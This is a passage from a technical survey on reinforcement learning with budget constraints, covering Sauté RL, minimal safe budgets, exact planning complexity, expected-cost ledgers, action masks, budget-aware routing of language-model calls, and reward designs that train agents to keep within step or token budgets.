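| 1 | 0.40 | can't afford it | cheap |
| 2 | 0.64 | can't afford it | cheap |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.80 | strong |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | either |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.928 | either |
| 6 | 0.9568 | 0.96 | strong |

The best values match the success rates found earlier by comparing whole lists of attempts. The table also covers every smaller budget, so an agent trained for a budget of 6 can use it with a budget of 3 without retraining.

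With a discount factor γ, the limit applies to $\sum_t\gamma^t c_t$ and the update changes slightly. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *SAUTE RL*, use

$$z_0=B,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing the remaining budget by γ gives the maximum cost the agent can incur at the next step. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the budget is 4. An attempt with cost 1 leaves 3 units. The next cost is multiplied by 0.9, so it can be at most 3/0.9 = 3.33. A strong attempt, with cost 3, then leaves (3.33 − 3)/0.9 = 0.37 for the step after that. Discounting both costs from the start gives the same result, since 4 − 1 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3 and 0.3/0.9² = 0.37.

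Dividing by γ at each step causes trouble in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, a cost from the first step counts for about 23,000 times its original size in the record after 1,000 steps. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) compared both forms on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and found that the discounted record performed far worse than plain subtraction. Moghimi and Ávila Pires suggest that this is because early costs stretch the range of values the agent must learn to handle, and because the benchmark's limit applies to undiscounted cost. Sootla and colleagues also set the cost discount to 1 in their experiments, so both groups use plain subtraction in practice.

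### Sauté RL

Filling in a table works if there are few states and budgets and someone knows the probabilities. Sootla and colleagues took the idea to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy. Their method, Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented"), is a layer of software around the task, so existing learning algorithms can run on it almost unchanged. The layer adds $z$ to the agent's observations and changes the objective. Sootla and colleagues minimise a task cost $c$ where others maximise a reward, and they replace it with

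$$\tilde c_n(s,z,a)=\begin{cases}c(s,a) & \text{if } z\ge 0,\\ n & \text{if } z<0.\end{cases}$$

In the ideal version, the penalty $n$ is infinite. If nothing in the task is random, they show that this version has the same optimal policies as the constrained problem. For random tasks, they prove that an optimal policy under the infinite penalty, if its expected cost is finite, is also optimal among policies that stay within the budget with probability one. This is because any chance of overspending would make the expected cost infinite. The theorem does not apply if no policy can stay within the budget with probability one, because then every policy has an infinite expected cost.

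Training with an infinite penalty is impossible, so another theorem covers finite $n$. Under mild assumptions, such as transition probabilities that vary continuously with the state and action, the augmented problem satisfies a Bellman equation for every finite $n$ and has an optimal policy that depends only on $s$ and $z$. As $n$ grows, the optimal values approach those of the ideal version, but Sootla and colleagues point out that the optimal policies may not.

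This is because an agent may still gain by overspending when the penalty is finite. Suppose an action raises the chance of a repair by 0.4 but exceeds the budget with probability $p$, for a penalty of $n$. The agent gains by taking it whenever $pn<0.4$. With $n=200$, which Sootla and colleagues used on one of their tasks, it accepts any risk below 0.2%. If an episode has finitely many steps, states and actions, a large enough $n$ prevents this, but choosing that $n$ requires knowing the probability of the rarest overrun.

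With a continuous range of actions there may be no such $n$. Suppose the agent chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1, which gives a reward of $x$ and an overrun with probability $x^2$. It maximises $x-nx^2$ by choosing $x=1/(2n)$, so it overspends with probability $1/(4n^2)$, which is small for large $n$ but never zero.

Very large penalties also interfere with learning. Sootla and colleagues tried six values of $n$ between 0 and 100,000 on a double-pendulum task with a budget of 40. The mean return was 75 at $n=0$, 84 at $n=1{,}000$ and 76 at $n=100{,}000$. Extreme episodes became rarer as $n$ rose to 100 and more common again at 10,000 and above. The team attributes this increase to numerical problems, because ordinary costs per step lie between 0 and 1. At least 95% of episodes stayed within the budget at every setting, even at $n=0$, probably because an agent in this task earns nothing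 more once it exceeds the budget.

They also tested how much the record itself contributes by keeping the penalty but hiding $z$ from the policy. On the double pendulum, the return fell sharply and the policy left much of its budget unspent, as expected when an agent can't observe how much remains. On a single pendulum, hiding $z$ made little difference, because every episode started from nearly the same position and spending at a given moment hardly varied. The policy could therefore do without the record, much as the repair agent could use a step count instead.

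Since the budget is only the starting value of $z$, an operator can change it after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, except that a few episodes exceeded the budget. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept costs within the limit more reliably.

In the single-pendulum tests, the Sauté versions of three standard algorithms never exceeded the budget, while Lagrangian methods and constrained policy optimisation sometimes did. On the harder Safety Gym tasks, Sauté RL also went over budget in a few episodes. The "almost surely" guarantee therefore applies to the exact solution of the infinite-penalty problem, which a trained network only approximates. Even a test with no violations can't show that the constraint holds with probability one. Sootla and colleagues used five training runs and 100 test episodes,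 or at most 500 episodes in total, and 500 episodes without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.6%.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires object that an episode that overspends by 1 incurs the same penalty at each later step as one that overspends by 100, so an agent that is already over budget gets little indication of how to improve. They credit this point to Jiang and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed a penalty that grows with the cost. Because Sauté RL merges the reward and the penalty into one signal, changing $n$ also invalidates all the state values the agent has learned.

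A third, theoretical objection draws on earlier work by Ávila Pires and colleagues. Dynamic programming, the kind of calculation behind the repair table, can't optimise an all-or-nothing criterion such as "within budget or not" if episodes never end and costs are discounted. This limits the theory of the ideal version but doesn't affect problems with a fixed number of steps, where the calculation is exact.

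Their own method, UCP, keeps separate estimates of future reward and future cost, and constrains the expected amount of overspending:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-b,\,0)\big]\le 0 .$$

In theory, this is again a hard budget, because the amount overspent is never negative. In training, though, UCP needs a small tolerance above zero. The table gives results for CarGoal1, a navigation task, with a budget of 25, from five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

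| Budget in the state? | Constraint applies to | Budgets in training | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | mean cost | 25 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| yes | mean cost | 25 | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| yes | mean cost | random | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| yes | overspending | 25 | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| yes | overspending | random | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

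Adding the budget to the state did not by itself reduce overruns. They became rare only when the constraint changed from mean cost to overspending. An agent that can see its budget but has to respect it only on average has no incentive to stop when the budget runs out. Even the strictest version overspent in 0.7% of episodes, so, as in the budget-as-state runs of Tetteh and Fleming, the policy could use the recorded budget but was not guaranteed to stay within it.

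### The smallest safe budget

An agent can be within its budget now and still be unable to stay there, because an action may commit it to costs later. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* therefore defines a minimal safe budget $k_*(s,a)$, the smallest budget with which the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be certain of never exceeding its limit, provided it acts well afterwards. The paper counts damage in whole units, at most one per step. The minimal safe budget satisfies

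$$k_*(s,a)=\max_{s'}\Big[\mathbf 1_d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k_*(s',a')\Big],$$

where the maximum runs over all states $s'$ that can follow, and $\mathbf 1_d$ is 1 if the move to $s'$ can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The formula has a maximum over next states because a guarantee must cover the worst outcome, and a minimum over next actions because the agent chooses those itself.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a harmless detour or a short cut. The short cut is harmless 99% of the time, but otherwise the robot slides into a ditch, which causes one unit of damage, and climbing out causes another. The minimal safe budget is 0 for the detour and 1 + 1 = 2 for the short cut, so a robot with a budget of 1 has to take the detour. A check that looked only one step ahead would allow the short cut, because the slide alone causes just one unit of damage. The minimal safe budgets would be the same if the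 probability of a slide were one in a million.

A policy is certain to respect the limit if and only if it never chooses an action with $k_*(s,a)$ above the remaining budget. In the repair problem, the agent can always stop without using any budget, so it only needs to check that the next attempt fits within the remaining budget.

To find $k_*$, one sets it to zero everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly. In the example, the first round gives 1 for both the short cut and climbing out. The second round raises the short cut to 2, and after that nothing changes. Starting from zero matters because adding the same constant to every $k_*$ gives another solution, and the correct solution is the smallest.

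The calculation requires a list of the transitions that can happen, but not their probabilities, so it needs less data than learning a good policy. If every possible transition has probability at least μ, then

$$N\ge\frac1\mu\,\ln\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}$$

trials of each state-action pair discover all of them with probability at least 1 − δ, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, 10 actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,520 trials per pair, and for μ = 0.001 to ten times as many. The weak point is μ, which one usually has to guess. If a costly transition never turns up in the trials, $k_*$ comes out too low and the guarantee is lost.

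### How hard exact planning is

McMahan and Zhu treat the general case, with random costs of any size, several budgets at once, and negative costs such as refuelling. Their method builds the augmented states forwards from the initial state with nothing spent. It considers every action that can't break the budget at the current step, adds the states and running totals that could result, and repeats. Any standard method can then solve the resulting MDP. Some augmented states may be dead ends in which every action risks going over budget. The solver gives these a value of minus infinity, so the plan avoids them. If the starting state also has that value, no policy can meet the constraint.

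McMahan and Zhu show that for any random policy that respects an anytime constraint, some deterministic policy also respects it and earns at least as much reward. Randomising therefore does not help here, although it can in problems with expectation constraints.

The method takes time proportional to $H S^2 A n D$, where $H$, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of steps, states and actions, $n$ is the largest number of different costs an action can have, and $D$ is the largest number of different running totals possible at any one step. Whether this is practical depends mostly on $D$. If all prices are whole cents and none is negative, a budget of 4.00 allows at most 401 totals, however long the episode. But 15 optional purchases priced at 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to 16,384, can produce 32,768 different totals, and each further purchase in the series doubles that number. McMahan and Zhu prove that planning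 takes polynomial time if the number of digits in the costs grows at most logarithmically with the size of the problem. Money and tokens come in whole units, so the exact method is usually practical for a single budget of moderate size.

In general, however, the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Each item becomes one step of an episode, at which the agent either takes the item or leaves it. The item's weight is the cost, its value is the reward, and the weight limit is the budget. Nothing in this problem is random, so the difficulty comes entirely from the hard limit. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that stays within them all is NP-hard in general, although it's trivial if the agent can always stop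 at no cost.

McMahan and Zhu save time by rounding each cost down to a multiple of a small unit ℓ, which leaves far fewer totals to consider. The resulting plan is at least as good as the true optimum, but it may overspend by up to ℓ per step, or $H\ell$ over $H$ steps. On random knapsack problems, the exact method took about a minute with 15 steps, while the rounded method took 2 seconds with 100 steps and an allowed overrun of 10%.

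For a hard budget $B$, the planner can reserve $\varepsilon$, the largest possible overrun, and plan for $B-\varepsilon$. The resulting policy never exceeds $B$, but it may perform much worse. In the repair problem, the best success rate is 0.88 with a budget of 4 and 0.80 with 3.99, so a reserve of 0.01 lowers it by eight percentage points. In McMahan and Zhu's experiments, the loss was small.

In 2025, McMahan extended the approximation to expectation and chance constraints, their anytime versions, and combinations of different types. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, achieves at least the optimal value, and exceeds the limits by at most ε. It was the first polynomial-time approximation for chance constraints, more than a decade after the question arose. McMahan also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can give a better kind of guarantee unless P = NP. At each step, the planner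 chooses how much budget to record for each possible next state, so the recorded amount need not equal the budget actually left.

### Realised and expected ledgers

A *realised ledger* tracks the budget left in the current episode by subtracting the actual cost after each step. An *expected ledger* tracks how much cost the agent may still incur on average from its current position. Moghimi and Ávila Pires describe earlier work on "budgeted MDPs" (Boutilier and Lu, 2016; Carrara and colleagues, 2019) as using the second kind. In that work, the policy observes a budget that limits expected cost. Either a planner assigns this budget or the policy selects it.

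Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, give a simple rule for an expected ledger. Let $V_C^*(s)$ be the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and let $Q_C^*(s,a)$ be the same quantity if the agent first takes action $a$. The agent may take only actions with $Q_C^*(s,a)\le b$, and after moving to state $s'$ it updates the ledger to

$$b'=V_C^*(s')+\frac{b-Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

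Each possible next state thus receives the least it needs on average, plus the same share of whatever was left over.

To compare the ledgers, suppose that the repair agent has 4 units left and can first open the machine for an inspection, at a price of 1. Half of the time it finds nothing wrong inside and can stop whenever it likes. The other half it finds a leak, which it must seal for 4 before it may stop. The lowest expected cost of an inspection is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Without discounting, the ledgers develop as follows:

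| | No leak | Leak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least further cost | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Realised ledger, 4 − 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected ledger, least further cost + (4 − 3) | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total cost if the agent spends the whole expected ledger | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Under the expected ledger, the inspection is allowed because 3 is below 4. If there is a leak, the ledger rises from 4 to 5, although the agent has only 3 units of its original budget left. If there is no leak, the ledger falls to 1. An agent that always uses up its ledger on a cheap repair attempt therefore spends 6 in total if there is a leak and 2 if there isn't. The average is exactly 4, so the expectation constraint holds even though half of all episodes exceed 4.

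A hard budget of 4 rules out the inspection, because the inspection's minimal safe budget is 1 + 4 = 5. Keeping the realised ledger makes this check possible but doesn't ensure that the agent makes it. An agent that combined the realised ledger with the test $Q_C^*\le b$ would open the machine, since the average cost of 3 is below 4, and half the time it would then incur a cost of 4 with only 3 units left. Brahmanage and Kumar introduced their update because of this kind of failure. The alternative is to keep the realised ledger and replace the average cost in the test with the worst-case cost, which is the minimal safe budget.

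Their guarantee follows from a short calculation. Substituting the definition $Q_C^*(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_C^*(s')]$ into the update gives $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[b']=b-c(s,a)$. The expected ledger therefore falls by exactly the cost on average, whereas the realised ledger does so in every case. The expected ledger also never drops below $V_C^*(s')$, so the agent always has at least one permissible action. Repeating the argument over all steps shows that the expected total cost is at most the starting budget. If only one next state is possible, the update reduces to $(b-c)/\gamma$ and the two ledgers coincide.

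The rule can be stricter than the expectation constraint requires, because it gives every outcome the same surplus budget even if that surplus would earn more reward in one of them. In a small grid world, where Brahmanage and Kumar could compute the true optimum, the loss of reward was small and disappeared as the moves became less random.

The method is designed to learn from recorded data, without further trials. Recording the remaining budget in the state suits this well because the budget does not affect how the environment behaves, so one recorded step can serve as an example for many different budgets. The resulting policies met the cost limit on average on each of 38 standard tasks. On PointButton1, one of these tasks, the mean cost was 0.79 times the limit, with a reported spread of ±2.10. A spread that wide means some of the results behind the average were well over the limit.

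## Making the budget limit binding

An agent that can see its remaining budget may still overspend, as the policies trained by Moghimi and Ávila Pires did. To make the limit binding, a designer has to restrict what the agent can do or change what it gains by overspending.

A *mask* removes actions that would exceed the remaining budget before the policy chooses. A repair agent with 2 units left can then only make an attempt that uses at most 2 units or give up. A *cut-off* leaves the choice to the policy and ends the episode when the budget is used up. If the agent asks for a strong attempt, which needs more than 2 units, the episode ends and the 2 units go unused. A *penalty* lowers the reward of episodes that exceed the budget. An agent trained with a penalty will usually learn to make the smaller attempt, but nothing prevents it from making the strong one.

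| Mechanism | Guarantee | Effect on learning, if active in training |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | No episode overspends, under the conditions below | The agent practises with the actions it can afford, and never experiences an overrun |
| Cut-off before payment | The same | Runs that would overspend end early, and the agent gets no data on what would have followed |
| Cut-off after payment | An episode overspends by less than the cost of its last action | The agent gets data only up to the action that crosses the limit |
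| Penalty | None for a single episode | The agent experiences overruns and learns to avoid them, but may accept some or become too cautious |

Designers often combine them, for example by training with a penalty and adding a mask or a cut-off in deployment.

### What a mask needs to know

*Classification with Costly Features as a Sequential Decision-Making Problem* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2019) describes a problem where a mask fully enforces a hard budget. A program has to classify something and can first acquire information about it, one piece at a time. In one example, an online service checks files for malware and has to answer within an agreed time. Each analysis takes a known amount of time, so the mask can offer only those that still fit into the time left. The program can always stop and answer without using more of the budget. For the average-budget version, Janisch and colleagues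 penalize the program for each piece of information it acquires and adjust the penalty during training. For the hard version they drop the penalty, because the mask already enforces the limit.

The guarantee holds only if the agent knows the cost of each action, or an upper bound on it, before acting, the meter that tracks spending is accurate, and the agent always has a zero-cost way to stop. If stopping can have a cost, the mask must also reserve enough budget for it by checking the minimal safe budget described earlier, not just the cost of the next action.

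When the conditions hold, the proof is short. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) gives it for mobile-phone base stations with an energy budget. A station uses a fixed amount of energy in each time slot when it is on and none when it is off. The mask forces a station off whenever it has less energy left than one slot requires, so its remaining energy never becomes negative. The argument makes no assumption about the policy, so the limit holds even for an untrained one.

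Suppose an agent has 4 units of its budget left and is considering a call to a language model. The call costs 0.5 units with probability 8/9 and 5 units with probability 1/9, so it costs 1 unit on average.

| Rule | Does the call go ahead? | Most the agent can spend | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask based on the average cost | yes, since 1 is below 4 | 5 | one call in nine breaks the limit |
| Mask based on the maximum cost | no, since 5 is above 4 | 0 | 4 units stay unspent |
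| Cut-off after payment | yes | 5 | one call in nine breaks the limit |
| Interrupting the call when it reaches 4 units | yes | 4 | one call in nine costs 4 units and returns an unfinished answer |

Only the interruption and the mask based on the maximum cost enforce the limit. The share of the budget that the mask leaves unused depends on how large the budget is compared with the most expensive call. If that call uses 5 units, the mask blocks calls only when fewer than 5 units are left, so less than 5% of a 100-unit budget goes unused, but all of a 4-unit budget does.

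A meter that counts only generated tokens doesn't limit the bill, because language model providers also charge for the text they receive. Calls that run at the same time can also exceed the budget. If 4 units are left and two calls can cost up to 3 units each, both will pass if the meter checks them before charging either. The meter avoids this by reserving the maximum cost when a call starts and releasing the unused part afterwards.

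Stopping can also use up part of the budget. In AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out errands in simulated phone apps, an agent must submit its finished task, and submitting takes a step. An agent with a step limit must therefore save one step for submitting.

### When the price is known only after the call

The cost of a language-model call depends on the length of the response, which nobody knows until the model has finished. In *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) study a router, a program that decides which of several models should handle each task in a stream. All tasks share one budget, so the whole stream counts as one episode here. Response lengths are heavy-tailed, meaning that even for the same model and prompt, most responses are of ordinary length but a few are extremely long. The maximum length can be very high. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, can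 produce up to 128,000 tokens in one response, and a mask that reserved money for that many would block most calls under a tight budget.

Qin and colleagues instead let a call start whenever any money is left, and halt the service after the first call that reaches or crosses the limit. They keep that call's response and count the task as solved if the response solves it. Because this rule doesn't interrupt a running call, total spending can exceed the budget by almost the full cost of one call.

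Under this rule, an expensive call can end the service for all later tasks, a loss that its price doesn't include. Qin and colleagues illustrate this with two models, a budget of 7.5 and one call per task. The predictable model always costs 4 and solves a task with probability 0.75. The risky model always solves the task, but it costs 1 with probability 0.8 and 9 with probability 0.2. The risky model has a higher success rate and a lower mean cost (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6), so a router that weighs success against mean cost will always choose it, even though it isn't always the best choice. The table gives the expected number of solved tasks for each first choice, if the router chooses optimally afterwards.

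| Tasks left | Risky model first | Predictable model first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| 6 | 3.69 | 3.70 |
| 7 | 3.95 | 3.70 |

With two tasks left, the risky model is better because there is little future service to lose. With three to six left, it is better to start with the predictable model. With seven or more, the risky model is better again, because the 4 units that the predictable model uses could cover four low-usage calls to the risky one.

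Under a hard budget, a mask based on maximum cost would never allow the risky model, whose maximum cost of 9 exceeds the budget of 7.5. The router could make one call to the predictable model but could not spend the remaining 3.5 units, so it would solve 0.75 tasks on average. With seven tasks, the router solves 3.95 on average under the halting rule, but 79% of streams go over budget, and spending can reach 15, twice the limit. The hard budget reduces the number of solved tasks this much because a single call can cost more than the whole budget.

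The routing method that Qin and colleagues propose, ADP-HT, estimates how expensive a call might plausibly become. It divides response lengths into $2^K$ ranges and estimates the probability that the response will exceed each boundary between them. It then picks the lowest boundary that the response is acceptably unlikely to exceed, and converts that length into a monetary cost. To score a model, the router multiplies this cautious cost estimate by a weight that rises when spending runs ahead of plan, and subtracts the result from an optimistic estimate of the chance of success. The risk of a long response therefore lowers a model's score but doesn't rule the model out.

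A coarse division worked well. Most experiments used $K=2$, which gives four ranges, and finer divisions brought no clear gain. Qin and colleagues compared the cost estimates with the actual charges and found that the share of calls that stayed within their estimate fell as $K$ rose. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this share was below the intended level once $K$ reached 4.

Accounting for expensive calls matters most when the budget is small. With a budget of $0.025, ADP-HT solved an average of 216 MATH500 mathematics problems and 85 GPQA questions, against 101 and 30 for the best competing method. On RouterBench, a collection of recorded model answers, the team replaced only the router's cautious cost estimate with an estimate of the mean. With a budget of $8.86, the cautious version scored 18,398 and the mean version 16,924. With $80.04, their scores were nearly equal, at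 20,273 and 20,263.

The overrun can also be tiny in practice. In a test on 844 programming problems with a budget of $0.8081, ADP-HT spent $0.8084 and solved 682 of them. The overrun was only 0.04% of the budget because a typical call cost about a tenth of a cent. An operator making many small calls can therefore use the halting rule and hold back a small reserve. The reserve makes overruns unlikely, but it rules them out only if it covers the most expensive call possible.

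### Teaching language models to keep to a budget

Lamb and colleagues, in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, examined how well training alone can keep an agent within its budget. They used the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions (4B and 9B) of the language model Qwen3.5. In AppWorld, the agent writes short Python programs that operate simulated apps, and the budget limits its steps, its calls to app functions, or the tokens it generates. In BabyAI, a text-based grid world where the agent looks for objects and opens doors, the budget limits the number of turns. Each policy is trained for one environment and one kind of budget, but it handles budgets of many sizes.

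The prompt includes the total budget, and after every turn the environment shows how much is left or how much the agent has overspent. The prompt also includes advice suited to the resource, such as putting several function calls into one program when the budget limits steps. To choose the training budgets for AppWorld, Lamb and colleagues first trained an agent on task success alone and measured its spending. They then used six budgets between the 1st and 90th percentiles of that distribution, so some were very tight and others comfortable.

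They report two measures. The first is the share of episodes in which the agent solves the task within the budget, which is also its success rate if a cut-off applies. The second is *natural compliance*, the share of episodes that stay within the budget when nothing cuts them off.

Budget information and advice were not enough to keep the models within budget. Without further training, the 9B model kept to its budget in fewer than half its episodes across the range of token budgets. Even with a generous budget of 36 steps, it solved only 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget, and the 4B model solved 19%. Training on task success alone raised success rates, but compliance remained weak even though these agents saw the same budget information.

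Lamb and colleagues then compared ten designs for making the budget matter in training. In most of them, a run within the budget earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The table shows what each design gives a run that spends 1.5 times its budget. Mean regret is the gap, in percentage points, between the best design's success rate within budget and the given design's rate at the same budget, averaged over eight experiments.

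| Design | Treatment of spending | Success at 1.5 × budget | Failure at 1.5 × budget | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | adjustable charge for crossing the limit, plus a charge that grows with the overrun | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 2.92 |
| Gate | no reward above the limit | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | charge for all spending, from the first action | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | smoothly growing charge above the limit | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.82 |
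| Sigmoid | smoothly growing charge that starts below the limit | 0.27 | −0.73 | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | reward for success shrinks exponentially with the overrun | 0.37 | 0 | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | −1 for any overrun | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | adjustable charge for crossing the limit | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | run ends at the limit | not reached | not reached | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | charge that grows with the overrun, up to 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.01 |

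The adjustable penalty in Dual and Rate is a multiplier that rises while more than 5% of the runs at a given budget exceed it. Linear-Mag probably came last because it is too lenient. It gives any success at least 0.5, however far over budget, and gives 0 for stopping in time without a solution, so an agent that can't finish within the budget does better by ignoring it.

Part of the difference between Dual and Rate follows from the learning algorithm, which runs each task eight times with the same budget and compares each run's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose the budget is 10 steps and all eight runs fail, one after 12 steps and the others after 18. Rate gives all eight the same negative reward, so no run scores above the average and the agent learns nothing. Dual also subtracts 0.1 from the short run's reward and 0.4 from each long run's. The short run's reward is then 0.26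 above the average, so the agent learns to take fewer steps even though it hasn't yet solved the task or met the budget. Such groups are likely early in training when budgets are tight.

Gate and Trunc both give no credit for a success that comes after the limit, but Gate lets an overspending run continue to its end, while Trunc cuts it off at the limit. Under Gate, if another run of the same task succeeds within the budget, the overspending run is worse than average, and training makes all of its actions less likely, including those after the limit. Under Trunc these later actions never happen, so the agent can't learn to avoid them. The cut-off also keeps every training run within the budget, so these runs don't show whether the agent would stop by itself. Gate's mean regret was 4.2 points lower than Trunc's, though Trunc's shorter runs made training faster.

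Gate-Neg generally had the highest natural compliance but a mean regret of 6.00. Both can be true because its penalty for overspending can make giving up the better choice. Suppose an agent near its limit can make one more attempt, which has a 0.4 probability of solving the task within the budget and otherwise fails and overspends. Under Gate, the attempt has an expected reward of 0.4, so the agent should try. Under Gate-Neg, the expected reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it should give up. Which design is better depends on whether the operator will add a cut-off in deployment. With a cut-off, the overrun can't happen, so giving up only loses a 40% chance of success. Without one, giving up avoids a 60% chance of an overrun.

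The 9B agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual also made more function calls per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 steps and about 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. The agent trained on success alone made about one call per step at every budget, although its prompt contained the same advice. The stronger designs also kept most of their advantage at budgets not used in training and, for step budgets, on ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks.

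No design complied perfectly at every budget, so Lamb and colleagues call for a cut-off when the budget is strict. The ranking of the designs is less certain, because most comparisons rest on one training run per design, the leading designs are less than a point apart, and both models belong to the same family. Every agent also received the advice in the prompt, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the rewards.

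### Enforcing the limit only in deployment

An enforcement mechanism added only after training will keep the agent within a hard limit, but the policy may not be the best one for that limit. In the repair problem, suppose the agent trains with no limit on attempts and a small penalty for each unit of money spent. It will learn to make cheap attempts until one works, because they repair more faults per unit spent than strong ones. If the operator then adds a mask that enforces a budget of 3, the agent makes at most three cheap attempts and repairs 78.4% of faults, while the best policy for that budget repairs 80%.

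*Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* follows this approach with a router that chooses between a small and a large language model at each step of a task. In deployment, the router may call the large model at most $K$ times per task, after which a mask leaves only the small model. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, for routers trained with a low and a high penalty on spending. "Large model first" is a simple rule that uses the large model until its calls run out.

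| Allowed calls to the large model | Large model first | Trained with a low price | Trained with a high price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.5% | 48.0% | 54.2% |
| 10 | 51.0% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| 15 | 54.5% | 60.0% | 55.5% |

The small model alone solves 40% of these tasks, and the large model alone solves 63.5% with about 20 calls. Neither router suits every budget. With a budget of 5 calls, the low-price router uses them too freely and does worse than the simple rule. With 15, the high-price router leaves 45% of its calls unused. Both routers' prompts included the number of remaining calls, but training had not taught them to adapt to it.

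The guarantee covers the number of calls to the large model, not the total cost. The small model also costs money, and in some tasks it costs more than the large one because it gets stuck and repeats itself. To enforce a limit in dollars, the system would need a way to stop when even the small model would exceed the budget.

The paper gives a reason for not training with the hard limit. If only runs that both succeed and stay within the budget earn a reward, the agent may see too few of them to learn much. Using an adjustable penalty instead can make the router stop using the large model before it has learned when that model helps. But the first objective is the same as Gate, which came second of ten in the comparison by Lamb and colleagues, so the difficulty is not universal. It probably depends on how often the starting policy already succeeds within the budget, and training on a range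 of budgets helps because the larger ones produce early successes.

Jeong and colleagues also switch their mask off during training, so that overruns occur and the stations can learn from them. Their work illustrates a further limitation of masks, which control total consumption but not its timing. If a station has enough energy for half of the time slots and stays on from the start, the mask switches it off halfway through, and it serves nobody for the rest of the episode. A fixed penalty per unit of energy doesn't help much, because it is the same for early and late use.

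One alternative is a penalty per unit of energy that starts at zero and rises while the station uses energy faster than planned, but it can react too late. Suppose that being on is worth 50 units per slot and uses one unit of energy, and that the budget covers 100 of 200 slots. The penalty then rises by 0.5 per slot and reaches 50 after 100 slots, just when the energy runs out. A policy trained on whole episodes can learn to save energy earlier. Jeong and colleagues found that rescaling the penalty made it work considerably better under tight budgets.

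*SeqRoute* (Xu, Zheng and Wang, 2026) trains a router to stay within a budget without a mask. The router chooses between two Llama models for each turn of a conversation of up to four turns. One model has 8 billion parameters, and the other has 70 billion and costs ten times as much per token. The router observes the remaining budget, receives a quality score between 0 and 1 for each answer, and loses 5 points if the budget runs out. It learns from recorded conversations, which the team replayed with five different budgets to produce examples of overspending. After training, the operator can also put a price on spending. The table gives results for a budget equal to the cost of 5,000 small-model tokens.

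| Router | Conversations that ran out of budget | Turns sent to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| SeqRoute, no added price | 24.3% | 39.3% |
| The same, without the budget in the state | 34.1% | 58.5% |
| SeqRoute, price 0.0001 | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| SeqRoute, price 0.0005 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Affordability rule | 0.1% | 57.4% |
| Always the small model | 0.1% | 0% |

Showing the router its budget helped, but a quarter of conversations still ran out of money, and 79.4% did when the budget was 1,500. Xu and colleagues report that their method brings the rate below 1%, but at that setting the router hardly ever uses the large model. The much simpler affordability rule chooses the large model whenever the remaining budget per remaining turn covers the estimated cost of a large-model answer. Conversations under this rule ran out of money as rarely as with the small model alone, even though it sent more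 than half of the turns to the large one. It spent more than SeqRoute on average (3,837 against 3,275 without an added price), but its low failure rate contradicts the paper's claim that SeqRoute strictly dominates budget-aware rules. Even this rule can't bring the failure rate to zero, because it estimates costs instead of bounding them, and because the router has to answer every turn with one of the two models and can't stop for free.

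## Meeting a performance target on average

As the repair problem showed, no finite budget can guarantee a repair in every episode, because a hard budget allows only a limited number of attempts and each attempt can fail, whatever happened before it.

The argument fails if one of its premises is false. In a deterministic task, a sequence of actions that works once will always work, so the owner can demand success in every episode as long as the sequence fits the budget. Even when success depends on chance, the number of failures may be limited. Someone with ten keys, one of which opens the lock, needs at most ten tries, because each failure rules out a key. If the number of attempts is unlimited, the agent succeeds with probability one, but no finite budget covers every episode. In other cases, the owner can only set a target for the share of episodes that succeed.

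### A hard budget and a success target in one problem

The owner now has two requirements, a hard budget $B$ and a success rate of at least τ. The cheapest way to satisfy both is the solution of

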